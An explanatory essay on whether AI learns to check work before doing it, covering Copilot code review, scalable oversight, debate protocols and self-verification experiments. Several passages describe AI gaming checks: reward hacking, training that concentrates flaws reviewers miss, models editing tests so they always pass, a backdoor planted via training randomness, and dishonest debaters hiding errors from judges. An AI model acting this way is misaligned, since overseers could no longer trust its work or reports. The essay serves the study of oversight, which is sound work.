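# Does AI Learn to Check Work Before or After It Learns to Do the Work?

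## What it means to automate checking or doing first

AI systems write programs, proofs, research papers and arguments, and they also judge such work. They may reach human level at one of these abilities before the other. If they learn to check work competently first, people will be able to use them to inspect expert work by the time machines produce it in bulk. But if they become competent at doing the work first, people will still have to inspect that large volume of work at their own speed.

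GitHub, a site where programmers keep shared code, already uses machines both to do work and to check it. A customer can ask Copilot, the site's AI, to write a change to a program. Copilot submits the change as a "pull request", a proposal to merge new code into the shared version. Automated tests can then run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the correct ones, although by default a person must first click a button to let them run, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*. Even if the tests pass, a project that requires approvals still needs one from someone other than the person who asked for the change. Since 1 September 2026, an approval can also come from AI. An administrator can turn on a setting, off by default, that lets Copilot's reviewing feature submit approvals that count toward the required number, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now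 approve pull requests* (2026). A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended full AI reviews to changes that Copilot's own coding agent writes.

AI can both write and review software changes. Will it match people first at doing the work or at checking it, in software, mathematics, research and persuasion?

### Generators, checkers and specifications

The generator is the system that does the work, and the checker judges it. One model can do both. A checker can also be a person, a set of tests, or a program that checks each step of a formal proof. The checker needs a specification, a statement of what the work should achieve.

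A program can pass its tests without meeting its specification. Suppose a library wants a program that charges 20 cents for each day a book is late, leaving out days when the library is closed. The tests try one book returned on time and one returned three days late, when the library was open on all three days. A program that charges for closed days too would pass both tests but fail to meet the specification. *LLM verification* (Cunningham, 2025) lists "passes a specific test" among the things that are easy to check and "fulfills a specification" among those that are hard to check.

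Often nobody has written the specification down, or nobody could. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, have verifiable success, and experts reliably agree on it. Fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria, though some are easy for people to judge, such as whether a picture contains a bus. The troublesome ones are hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which people also make systematic errors in judging. One example from the paper is deciding how much a body of experiments proves about the safety of a new model.

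Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI, often with help from other AI, on tasks that people cannot judge well unaided. The term comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which uses the example of a robot that cleans an office. A user would need a few hours of close inspection to judge how good the cleaning was, which is too long to repeat for each of the robot's many training attempts. The trainers therefore use a quicker check, such as whether any dirt is visible, and a robot that hides the mess under the rug scores well on it.

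The office is short of time, but supervisors can also be short of skill. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define the problem as supervising an AI that may be better than its supervisors at most of what the task requires. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the example of human judges who grade AI-written code but cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, expect the shortage of time to come first, with the volume of AI output overwhelming reviewers long before the output becomes too hard for experts to understand.

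### Three senses of "first"

"First" can refer to accuracy, to cost, or to what people actually hand over.

On accuracy, the question is whether AI matches people at judging a kind of work before or after it matches them at producing it.

Measured by cost, checking or doing is automated when a machine can do it for less than a person would charge. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) makes a similar but not identical comparison, between the cost of having a machine do a task and the cost of having a *person* verify the result. The machine's cost falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The person's cost is w × t / S, where w is the expert's wage, t is the wait until the truth about the work comes out, and S is the expert's stock of experience. The wait is milliseconds for an error that a compiler catches and years for a venture capital investment. In this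 model checking stays the expensive part, but partly by definition. Once a check becomes measurable, as when a program passes a unit test (a small automatic test of one piece of code), the paper reclassifies it as doing. A set of tests that replaced a thousand hours of human review would count as automated doing, and checking would still look like the last human job. This limits how well the model supports the view that checking is automated last.

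People decide whether to hand a task or its checking over to AI, and they can decide on poor grounds. GitHub's new setting lets them hand over approval. In AI research, Bodkin and colleagues cite a scale of automation on which one level has the AI "leading", meaning that it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. Checking is still officially the person's job at that level, but Bodkin and colleagues point out that the definition does not require the person to understand what they approve.

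The three senses can give three different answers. An AI review on GitHub usually takes less than 30 seconds, and a busy team might turn on AI approvals for the speed, whether or not the reviews are good. A company might instead require a human signature long after AI has become better than people at checking the work, because it wants a person to be accountable for the result.

### Human level, but which humans?

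A claim that AI has reached "human level" means little unless it specifies which humans. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, observe that such claims depend on both the benchmark and the sample of people, who are often whoever was easy to recruit. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes comparing AI with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. That comparison is sensible for general cognitive ability but nearly useless for checking research mathematics, because an AI could easily beat such a sample and still be no help to a journal editor. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of what AI models can do in chemistry and biology, requires developers to state how many people were in the comparison group, what qualifications they had and how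 they were recruited.

The people who do a job are often not the people who check it, so an AI's work and its checking need separate human comparison groups. In a software project, for example, contributors submit changes and maintainers decide whether to accept them. An AI might write code as well as the average contributor but review it worse than the average maintainer. The conditions also matter, because code is easier to review when the reviewer can run it as well as read it.

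Comparing a model only with itself doesn't show which ability reaches human level first. Researchers often measure the generation-verification gap, the difference between how well a system checks work and how well it does the same work. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 problems and judges 80 of 100 proposed solutions correctly, while a group of experts solves 50 and judges 90 correctly. The model is 20 points better at checking than at doing, but it has overtaken the experts only at doing, because their gap is 40 points. If checking is easier for everyone, as many researchers believe, we would expect a positive gap whichever ability reaches human level first.

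### How good a checker has to be

A checker can pass work that is wrong (false acceptance) or fail work that is right (false rejection). Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, can hide both errors. If 900 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, a checker that rejects everything is 90% accurate but useless. Balanced accuracy averages the share of right work accepted and the share of wrong work rejected, so it gives that checker 50%, the same as a coin toss.

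Suppose a hypothetical checker accepts 90% of correct work and 5% of incorrect work, so its balanced accuracy is 92.5%. It checks 1,000 outputs from a weak generator, which gets 100 right, and 1,000 from a strong generator, which gets 900 right.

| | Weak generator (100 right) | Strong generator (900 right) |
|---|---|---|
| Right work accepted | 90 | 810 |
| Wrong work accepted | 45 | 5 |
| Right work rejected | 10 | 90 |
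| Wrong work rejected | 855 | 95 |
| Share of accepted work that is wrong | 33% | 0.6% |

Both columns use the same checker. With the weak generator, a third of the work the checker accepts is wrong. With the strong generator, almost all the work it accepts is right, but nearly half of what it rejects is also right and goes to waste.

How good a checker must be therefore depends on the generator. Suppose a user will tolerate one wrong item in every hundred accepted, and the checker accepts 90% of right work. To stay within that limit, the checker can pass at most about 0.1% of the weak generator's wrong work, but about 8% of the strong generator's. A checker as good as human experts can be far too lax for the weak generator and stricter than necessary for the strong one.

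Higher volume can still increase the number of errors that get through. If the strong generator is also fast and produces 10,000 outputs, the checker passes 50 wrong ones, compared with 45 from the weak generator's 1,000. The share of bad work is much smaller, but whether the result is an improvement depends on how much harm one bad item can do.

Balanced accuracy also hides the difference between the two error rates. A second checker that accepts 95% of right work and 10% of wrong work also scores 92.5%. On the weak generator's output, it accepts 95 right items and 90 wrong ones, so nearly half of what it passes is wrong. When the danger is accepting wrong work, readers need to see the two error rates separately.

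### Honest mistakes and work shaped to pass

The arithmetic so far assumes that the checker misses the same share of wrong work whatever the source. This is roughly true for ordinary mistakes, which don't depend on who will check the work, but not when the generator has learned from the checker's verdicts.

Suppose that of every 100 wrong outputs, 95 contain a flaw that the checker always catches and 5 contain a flaw that it never catches. Its false acceptance rate is 5%. If the generator is then trained by rewarding whatever the checker accepts, it gradually stops producing outputs with the detectable flaw, because they receive no reward. Outputs with the undetectable flaw receive full reward, so the generator keeps producing them. Once the detectable flaw is gone, all the remaining wrong outputs contain the undetectable one, and the false acceptance rate has risen from 5% to 100% although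 the checker has not changed. Real training is messier, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human approval similarly concentrates the remaining errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

This problem can arise without any intent to deceive. Bowkis and colleagues find it even when they set aside deliberate sabotage. The robot with its rug is a small example of reward hacking, in which a system scores well on a check without doing the task the check was meant to measure.

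Auditors face a similar difficulty with people. An archived American auditing standard, PCAOB's *AU Section 316A*, warns that an auditor cannot be certain of detecting a material misstatement, partly because people who commit fraud conceal it, often through collusion or false documents. An auditor's record of finding honest mistakes is therefore a poor guide to how well that auditor will detect fraud.

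Some honest mistakes are also hard to catch, because they do not look like human ones. An AI researcher might give a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Bowkis and colleagues think a human researcher is unlikely to make this mistake, so a reviewer used to human errors may not think to look for it. Anyone who claims that AI checks at human level should therefore say whose mistakes it was checking, and whether whoever made them had practised against the checker.

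### What each kind of evidence can show

Theorists can prove that, for certain well-defined problems, checking an answer takes less computation than finding one. Such a proof applies to every machine that meets its assumptions, but it does not show whether a particular trained model benefits from this difference, or whether reviewing a research paper resembles the problems in the proof.

A controlled experiment can have one model both do and check the same problems and count its errors exactly, but only if the experimenter knows the right answers. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Leike, 2024) describes supervision as a yes-or-no judgment where nobody knows the correct answer, and lists the usual substitutes for knowing it. One is to run the code and see what happens, but many questions have no such test, and some tests shouldn't be run, such as letting an AI agent act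 to find out whether it would harm somebody. Another is to plant a flaw in a piece of work, which makes the altered version very likely to be the worse of the two, but it is hard to make planted flaws resemble natural ones. Experiments therefore tend to use work with answers that are easy to confirm, which is where a checker is most likely to look good.

Only a comparison with experts can show whether AI reaches human-level accuracy first at checking work or at doing it. The comparison requires accuracy figures for people in both roles. It is also only as reliable as the experts, who disagree with one another and get tired, and Leike notes that at some point there will be no better experts left to hire.

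In a randomized trial, researchers randomly assign people or teams to work with or without an AI checker. This can show whether the checker changes the quality of the finished work, which error rates alone cannot show. But a trial of an AI reviewer provides no evidence about AI authors unless it tests them too, and the model may be out of date by the time the results come out.

Records of use are the only direct evidence of which tasks people have handed over to AI. They are weak evidence of accuracy, since a team may adopt an AI reviewer because it is quick or because a rival has one. They also undercount false acceptances. People usually complain when their work is wrongly rejected, but bad work that everyone has approved is recorded as a success until something breaks.

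## Theoretical arguments on whether checking is easier than doing

Many researchers expect AI to become good at checking before it becomes good at doing, because recognizing a right answer usually takes less effort than finding one. For example, someone solving a sudoku may write in and erase dozens of digits, while someone checking the finished grid only has to confirm that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains every digit once.

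### Search, recognition and P versus NP

Factoring shows how much easier checking can be than doing. Checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication, while finding those factors by trying primes in order takes 23 divisions. For a product of two 1,000-digit primes, the check takes about a million single-digit multiplications by the school method, which a computer does in a split second. Trying primes in order would take more than 10⁹⁹⁵ divisions. Faster methods exist, but *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) still describes finding the two primes as practically impossible.

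Computer scientists express the idea that checking is easier than doing as the conjecture P ≠ NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. For example, a completed grid proves that a sudoku puzzle has a solution, and a computer can check it in polynomial time for grids of any size. Every problem in P is also in NP, because the checker can solve the problem itself without a proof. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, which would mean that some answers are quick to check but slow to find.

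Even if they are right, P ≠ NP is weak support for a forecast about AI. It concerns the hardest cases of a problem as the cases grow without limit, and a problem can be hard in its worst cases but easy in nearly all the cases that come up in practice. It doesn't guarantee that factoring is hard, since factoring could be in P while other problems in NP are not. It also concerns how many steps an exact method needs, whereas a trained model makes mistakes both in doing the work and in checking it.

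Unclear tasks are not in NP. The discussion under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), a post by John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend), gives the example of a shopper who wants the refrigerator that best serves their own long-term values. Nobody can write down a test that the best refrigerator would pass and every other would fail, so the problem is not in NP. One commenter objected that it isn't a computational problem at all, because nobody can describe any procedure for solving it, however slow. If so, complexity theory is irrelevant to choosing a refrigerator and to most of what people ask of a research assistant.

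### Leike's case for other fields

Leike (2022), in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, used examples from outside complexity theory to argue that evaluation is easier than generation across many fields. Spectators who could never play professional football can see who is winning. Shoppers can compare two smartphones without being able to build either. An employer spends much less time judging an employee's work than the employee spends doing it. If those judgments were worthless, firms that skipped them would outcompete firms that made them.

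Leike argues that academic research is easier to check than to do, citing NeurIPS, an AI conference that had separate committees review the same papers. Writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours by Leike's estimate, and four reviews take about 12 hours in total, yet the committees agreed on acceptance or rejection 77% of the time. Committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would still have agreed on 62.5% of them, mostly on rejections, so the 77% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Committees can also agree because they share a blind spot. Leike limits the conclusion to writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS, which is not quite the same as writing a correct paper.

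Leike thinks that alignment research, like work in the other fields, is probably easier to judge than to do, though the other fields don't prove it. Leike argues that if it were no easier to judge, a person who solved the alignment problem could not convince anyone else, and every AI developer would have to solve it again. That would be bad for human researchers as well as automated ones, but it is not a reason to think that judging is easier.

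The examples also come from activities that people keep up partly because they can judge the results. Spectator sports, for instance, would struggle to draw crowds who couldn't follow the score. Leike acknowledges that bad products flood the market when buyers can't judge quality, as with nutritional supplements that only a laboratory can test. For some tasks, checking is harder than doing. Signing your name is easier than telling whether a squiggle is your signature, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than deciding whether a block of encrypted data contains one.

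Leike adds two caveats that matter more for AI. First, work by someone trying to fool the checker may be much harder to evaluate than honest work. A malicious AI could plant a backdoor in a new model just by controlling the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who had never heard of the trick would miss it. Second, reviewers who suspect that a program is dangerous can't run it, so rewriting it from scratch might be easier than finding the hidden flaw.

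### The halting example and the replies to it

Wentworth argued against the general claim that checking is easier than doing in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. It is trivial to write a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running, since a program that prints a single word and ends will do. But no method can decide, for every possible program, whether it halts. If a checker always answered correctly, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on the program's own text and does the opposite of the verdict, looping forever if the verdict is "halts" and stopping if it is "never halts". The checker would be wrong about this program whichever verdict it gave, so no such checker can exist.

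Rice's theorem goes beyond halting and rules out a general test for any non-trivial property of what programs do, so there can be no perfect bug finder, according to the newsletter Computer Things. A tool for a narrow class of programs can still work, because the theorem applies only to the general case.

Wentworth concludes that people get the intuition that checking is easier than doing from NP, a class of problems whose solutions are easy to check by definition. In his view, NP supports only the claim that "among problems for which verification is easy, verification is easier than generation".

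Commenters replied that this contest favors the generator, which may pick any program, while the checker has to handle all of them. In practice, a checker can reject anything unclear. One commenter compared this to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. A twelve-inch pile is easy to approve, and although checking a pile of 6.0000001 inches would require very precise instruments, the customer can just ask for a taller one. This means rejecting some correct work to avoid accepting incorrect work, which is reasonable when clear candidates are plentiful.

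The checker can also demand a proof along with the work. For example, anyone can multiply two secret primes and announce that the product has exactly two prime factors. Confirming this from the product alone means factoring it, but confirming it is easy if the generator supplies the two primes. Another commenter argued more generally that if people may choose any valid kind of proof, checking the answer to a yes-or-no question can never be harder than finding a proof of it, because the checker can ignore the proof and redo the generator's work. That is true, but it doesn't much help a checker who can't do that work.

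Computer scientists have compared checking and doing for statements about programs, such as "this variable is never negative". Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato proved that finding sound statements and checking given ones are equivalent problems when the set of possible statements is finite, and that finding them is harder when the set is infinite. So even for problems that no algorithm can solve in every case, such as the halting problem, checking is no harder than doing if both concern the same program.

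The reply to "ask for another" was that the work may come from an adversary. Sending work back helps only when the checker can tell that it is unclear, and an adversary would look for work that seems clear but is wrong. On this view, reviewing papers and catching fraud seem easy only because nobody expects the reviewer or the auditor to catch everything.

The optimists answered that delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching a flaw, and that a second AI can look for flaws. Leike makes the same point in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, arguing that people are bad at finding all the bugs in a large program but can confirm a bug a model points out much more easily than find it themselves. One of the optimists looked at entries to a contest for innocent-looking malicious code and thought lay readers could quickly recognize the tricks once someone pointed them out.

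I find this persuasive for confirming flaws, less so for confirming their absence.

A single example can prove that a program has a bug, but not that it is free of bugs. So when an AI assistant stops finding bugs, the reviewer still has to decide whether none are left or the assistant can't find the rest.

### "Easier" is not the same as "easy"

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, has sometimes said that verification is easier than generation. In the 2024 post, Wentworth suspects that this statement rests on a stronger belief, that checking is generally *easy*, and rejects that belief. Wentworth claims that most household goods have flaws that buyers don't notice and would gladly pay to remove. For example, a desk and screen may force the neck into an awkward angle, and the owner only feels the effect hours later.

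Commenters disputed this account of Christiano's view. One argued that unnoticed flaws in a chair show that checking is harder than doing only if building a better chair would be easier than noticing the flaws.

Both sides can be right. If a program takes 1,000 hours to write and 300 hours to check properly, checking is easier than writing, but a supervisor with one free afternoon doesn't have time for either. Comparing checking time with writing time bears on which ability a machine is likely to acquire sooner, while comparing checking time with the supervisor's available time bears on whether people can supervise the machine.

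In the comments on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, a critic also accused Wentworth of sliding from "some properties are hard to check" to "most important properties are hard to check". Wentworth denied needing the second claim. If people can't survive a system unless it has a certain property, and nobody can check that property, then they can't safely delegate making the system safe, however many other properties they can check. This argument is strong for catastrophic risks but much weaker for ordinary work, where a missed flaw costs money and somebody fixes it later.

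### How a weak checker can question a strong prover

A checker can question whoever did the work as well as read the work. Suppose a colour-blind man holds a red ball and a green ball that look identical to him, and a friend claims that they differ. The man hides them behind his back, swaps them or not at random, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. A friend who can't see a difference has an even chance of guessing right each time, and about one chance in a million of guessing right 20 times in a row. After 20 right answers, the man can be confident that the balls differ, even though he can't see the difference himself.

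*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes an interactive proof as an exchange in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weak verifier. The verifier should accept true statements and, with high probability, reject false ones. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) recounts the result that a polynomial-time verifier can use such an exchange to check any computation that uses a polynomial amount of memory (the class of problems called PSPACE), even if the computation takes exponential time.

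These results need a mathematically exact definition of the task. If the task depends on human judgment, the verifier can ask for a judgment but can't inspect the rule behind it, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the main theorems are then false. Chen and colleagues explain that this is because a verifier has to check all of a million judgments if the conclusion depends on every one being right. They show that one prover can still be enough when the conclusion would still hold with a small share of wrong judgments, because the verifier can then rely on spot checks. If at least 10% of the judgments must be wrong for the conclusion to fail, 44 random checks have a 99% chance of finding a wrong one.

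Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed instead that two AIs argue in short statements and a person picks the winner. Training rewards each AI for winning. In one of their examples, an AI called Alice claims that there are 78,500 primes below one million, when there are 78,498. She must also say how many lie in each half of the range. Her two numbers have to add up to 78,500, so at least one is wrong, and the other AI, Bob, points to it. Alice then splits that half, and so on. After about 20 rounds they are arguing over a single number, and the person only has to test whether it is prime.

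Each round of argument extends what the judge can decide. By checking one AI's answer, the judge can decide questions of the form "is there an answer the judge would accept?", which make up the class NP. With an opponent, the judge can decide whether there is an answer that survives every reply, and each further round adds another layer of replies. Irving and colleagues proved that with polynomially many rounds and perfect play, a polynomial-time judge can decide any problem in PSPACE. Unlike the result for a single prover, this one still holds when the task involves black-box judgments.

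The judge also needs to read very little. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), Alice writes down the result of every step of a computation, and Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. For a computation built from s elementary logical steps, the judge reads at most log₂ s + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million steps. Most of those bits give the location of the disputed step.

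Irving and colleagues based their hopes on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but said that whether this is true in any given setting is an empirical question. Their theorem also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

### Obfuscated arguments

Real debaters have limited abilities. Drawing on experiments with human debaters, *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument that both sides know is wrong but in which neither can find the error. Its example is RSA-2048, a huge number known not to be prime, although its factors are unknown. The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X, and is therefore prime. One of the two claims must be false, but the honest debater would have to find a factor to say which.

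Barnes and Christiano think a judge could probably see through that example. The physics arguments in their experiments were harder to judge. The dishonest debater repeatedly chose a plausible sub-claim with about an even chance of being true, and built on it until the error was somewhere in a large tree of statements. Honest arguments can be just as long. If an argument has 10,000 steps and one fatal flaw, checking 100 steps at random has only a 1% chance of finding it.

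One remedy is to make Alice write out the whole argument in steps a person could judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues showed in 2023 that an honest debater can then win with a reasonable amount of computation, while the human judges only a fixed number of steps. But an AI may reach its answer through short reasoning that a person can't follow. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version a person could judge may be far too long for the AI to produce.

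*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes who has to find the flaw. Alice breaks her claim into sub-claims, and Bob only estimates how likely each one is to be true. Alice must then pick an estimate and argue that it is too high or too low. If she has hidden an error so well that she can't find it herself, Bob can give her sub-claims low probabilities and she can't show that he is wrong. The protocol errs toward false rejection, because Bob can also defeat some correct arguments, namely those whose conclusion would change with tiny changes in the probabilities. The protocol was also hard to check, as the first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which three researchers who are now among its authors found and fixed.

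A newer protocol replaces the estimates with sampling. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) imagine a claim that is true if most papers in a field are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says 66 qualify. If the claim is false, at most 49 qualify, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob picks one of the 66 at random and has about a one-in-four chance of catching her. If Alice says only 50 qualify, a single error could overturn the result, and Bob wins by showing that her argument is too sensitive.

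Each sub-claim may need its own debate. With three levels of debate, Bob's chance of reaching a false statement at the bottom is at least (1/4)³, or 1 in 64, so about 300 repetitions catch a false claim 99% of the time. Checking every branch would take 99³ judgments, nearly a million. On each question, honesty is the best strategy for both debaters whatever the other does, whereas the earlier protocol's guarantee held only on average. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can do substantially better.

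These protocols reduce the number of human judgments without improving them. In the theorems, the person's verdict on the last small question counts as the truth. If people err systematically on small questions, as they may on fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, even a flawless debate will reach the wrong answer.

### Verifier's law

A good checker can also be used to train a generator, which complicates any forecast that checking will come first. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a check scores them, and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, proposes that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify, and lists five conditions that make training easier:

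- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- Many solutions can go through the check at once.
- The verdict closely follows the quality of the solution, with little noise.
- The check can rank solutions to the same problem, so that partial progress earns some reward.

Finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 smaller ones of equal size meets all five conditions. Google's AlphaEvolve, a system that generates candidate solutions and keeps improving the best, has worked on problems of this kind. People can also make a task easier to check by writing an answer key or good tests in advance. Other tasks are hard to make checkable. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

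Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks that researchers have proposed. But, as Wei notes, benchmarks that are hard to score rarely become popular, so this evidence includes few of the hard-to-check tasks needed to test the law. Even a perfect check may not be enough for a model to learn a task. The factors of a 2,000-digit number can be checked quickly and exactly, but a model gets no reward for a near miss, so it gets none at all if it never guesses a correct factor.

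If verifier's law is roughly right, AI may only briefly be able to check a kind of work without being able to do it, because developers can use the checker to train a generator. Developers can also use a proof checker or a set of tests to train a model to do the work before any model has learned to judge such work by reading it. The law therefore predicts that AI will do well where a good check exists, whether or not the check is an AI.

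The law can tolerate quite a lot of noise if the checker's errors are random. If a checker accepts 90% of right work and 5% of wrong work, an attempt with probability p of being right gets an average reward of 0.05 + 0.85p. This rises with p, so training still favours right work. If the checker accepts 60% of right work and 50% of wrong work, the average reward is 0.5 + 0.1p. This also rises with p, but telling a better approach from a worse one can take around 100 times as many attempts as with a perfect check. Repeating the check helps when the errors are independent. If three checks each have a 5% chance of passing a wrong answer, a majority of them will pass it only 0.7% of the time.

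Systematic errors in checking are much worse than random ones, because repeating the check doesn't remove them and training selects for outputs that exploit them. Li and colleagues mention that when training environments for software are slightly misconfigured, AI systems often cheat, for example by editing the tests so that they always pass.

An AI checker could therefore match expert reviewers at catching ordinary mistakes and still give verdicts that are poor training data. In mathematics, where a proof checker rarely passes a false step, AI should learn to do the work well soon after it learns to check it well. In a field where reviewers share blind spots, the delay could be much longer between AI matching those reviewers and training on its verdicts producing equally good researchers.

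## Experiments in which the same model solves and checks

Theory leaves open whether a trained model is better at checking than at doing, so researchers have tested it. They have a model attempt problems with known answers, often many times each. Then they show the attempts to the same model, without the answer key, and ask which are right. They grade both the attempts and the model's judgments against the key, which gives one score for solving and another for checking. Because the same model does both, the scores can't differ just because one model was trained better than another.

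In most of these experiments, the answer key contains only final answers. A checker that rejects a correct answer because the reasoning behind it is faulty is marked wrong, so the results may not apply to grading proofs, where every step must be correct.

### Measuring the gap

Raw scores in the two roles are awkward to compare. A model that guesses gets about half of all yes-or-no verdicts right, but it will almost never guess the solution to a maths problem. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, put both roles in the same units by letting the model filter its own answers. If J(f) is the average quality of model f's answers, and f[w] stands for the same answers reweighted by the model's own verdicts, then

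gap(f) = J(f[w]) − J(f).

The simplest weighting throws away every answer the model rejects. The gap is then the accuracy of accepted answers minus the accuracy of all answers.

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each problem in a set and, like the hypothetical checker described earlier, accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. About 67% of the answers it accepts are then right, compared with 10% of all its answers, so the gap is about 57 percentage points.

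A user who needs one answer per problem could let the model try ten times and choose at random among the answers it accepts. The model accepts at least one of the ten 77% of the time, and the chosen answer is then right two-thirds of the time, so the user succeeds about 51% of the time. With a perfect checker, the user would succeed whenever any of the ten answers was right, which happens 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The imperfect checker still helps, since a single try succeeds only 10% of the time. With 100 tries, a perfect checker would bring success close to 100%, but success with the imperfect one levels off at about 67%, because a third of the answers it accepts are wrong however many tries there are.

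The size of the gap depends on the generator as well as the checker. If the same checker judged a model that is right 90% of the time, the accepted answers would be 99.4% right, and the gap would be only 9 points. Song and colleagues therefore also use a relative gap, which divides the improvement by the largest improvement possible. The relative gap is 63% for the weak generator and 94% for the strong one. The gap in points is much larger for the weak generator, even though the checker is the same, so a gap means very little unless the measure is stated.

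### Early results that disagree

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models at OpenAI to summarize some aspect of a text, judge whether a summary had flaws, and critique it. One critique in their data was that a story supposedly set in a medieval kingdom takes place in a video game. Larger models were better at critiquing their own summaries, even though the flaws in those summaries were harder to find. People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who didn't see them.

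However, the models' written critiques did not clearly catch up with their yes-or-no verdicts as the models got larger. A model might detect that a summary was flawed but be unable to say how. That is a serious limitation for a supervisor, who can confirm a flaw once it is pointed out but must take an unexplained verdict on trust.

West, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, compared models with people and reached a more pessimistic conclusion about checking. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tasks from 13 language datasets, including continuing a dialogue and summarizing a news story. The models first wrote answers, which crowd workers marked, and then tried to pick the right answer from a set of candidates. On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one of the two models beat people at writing answers but lost to them at picking. GPT-4 picked the right summary every time when the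 wrong ones were obviously wrong, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong, while people stayed consistently accurate.

Those models are long out of date, and the human scores came from two different groups. The people who wrote the datasets' reference answers supplied the writing, and crowd workers did the picking. The two studies are still compatible, because Saunders and colleagues compared large models with smaller ones, whereas West and colleagues compared models with people. A model can keep getting better at criticizing itself and still be worse at it than people are.

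### Sudoku and facts

The gap varies between models on the same task. Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question from models of several families and had each model judge each of its own answers once. On school and competition maths, the smallest models gained nothing from filtering their answers. With some ways of asking for the verdict, the relative gap grew steadily with the amount of computation used to train the model.

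Song and colleagues found that most models gained nothing from filtering their own answers to four-by-four sudoku puzzles, even though a finished grid is much quicker to check than to fill in. A Qwen-2 model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) solved 2% of the puzzles, and filtering didn't help. The 72-billion-parameter version solved 9%, and filtering added 17 points. The rules for checking a grid were the same for both, but only the larger model could apply them reliably. Song and colleagues suspect that the smaller models' training data included plenty of maths checking but very little sudoku checking.

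On trivia questions, even the largest Qwen-2 model gained less than one point from checking its own answers, although it answered 41% of the questions correctly. Song and colleagues had expected this, reasoning that a model either learned a fact in training or did not, so looking at an answer again would not help.

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) invented 150 facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and trained eight open models on ten differently worded sentences about each. As training went on, they tested whether each model could supply the answer and whether it could tell right answers from wrong ones. The models learned to judge answers before they could supply them. More exposure to the facts usually closed the gap, but never did for one small model, Phi-4 Mini.

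The same pattern appeared in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 with real facts from 2002 to 2024. Davidson and colleagues chose closing values of the S&P 500 share index, scores of NBA basketball games and winning lottery numbers, which the web covers to very different degrees. The models could neither recall nor judge the facts with the least coverage. With more coverage, they could judge answers that they couldn't reliably recall, and with plenty, they could do both. They never fully reached that last stage for lottery numbers.

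For NBA games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 recalled the score 50% of the time. As a checker, it accepted 80% of right scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones, for a balanced accuracy of 84%. Most of the 34-point gap between 50% and 84% comes from the way balanced accuracy is calculated. A checker that recalled scores no better than GPT 5.4 and accepted only those that matched its recollection would accept half of the right scores and reject nearly all the wrong ones, for a balanced accuracy of about 75%. Only the nine points above that are evidence that the model can recognize scores it can't recall.

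Differences in method probably explain part of the disagreement with Song and colleagues. Their trivia questions mixed facts at every level of exposure, and each model judged its own wrong answers, which it may be more likely to accept than wrong answers from another source.

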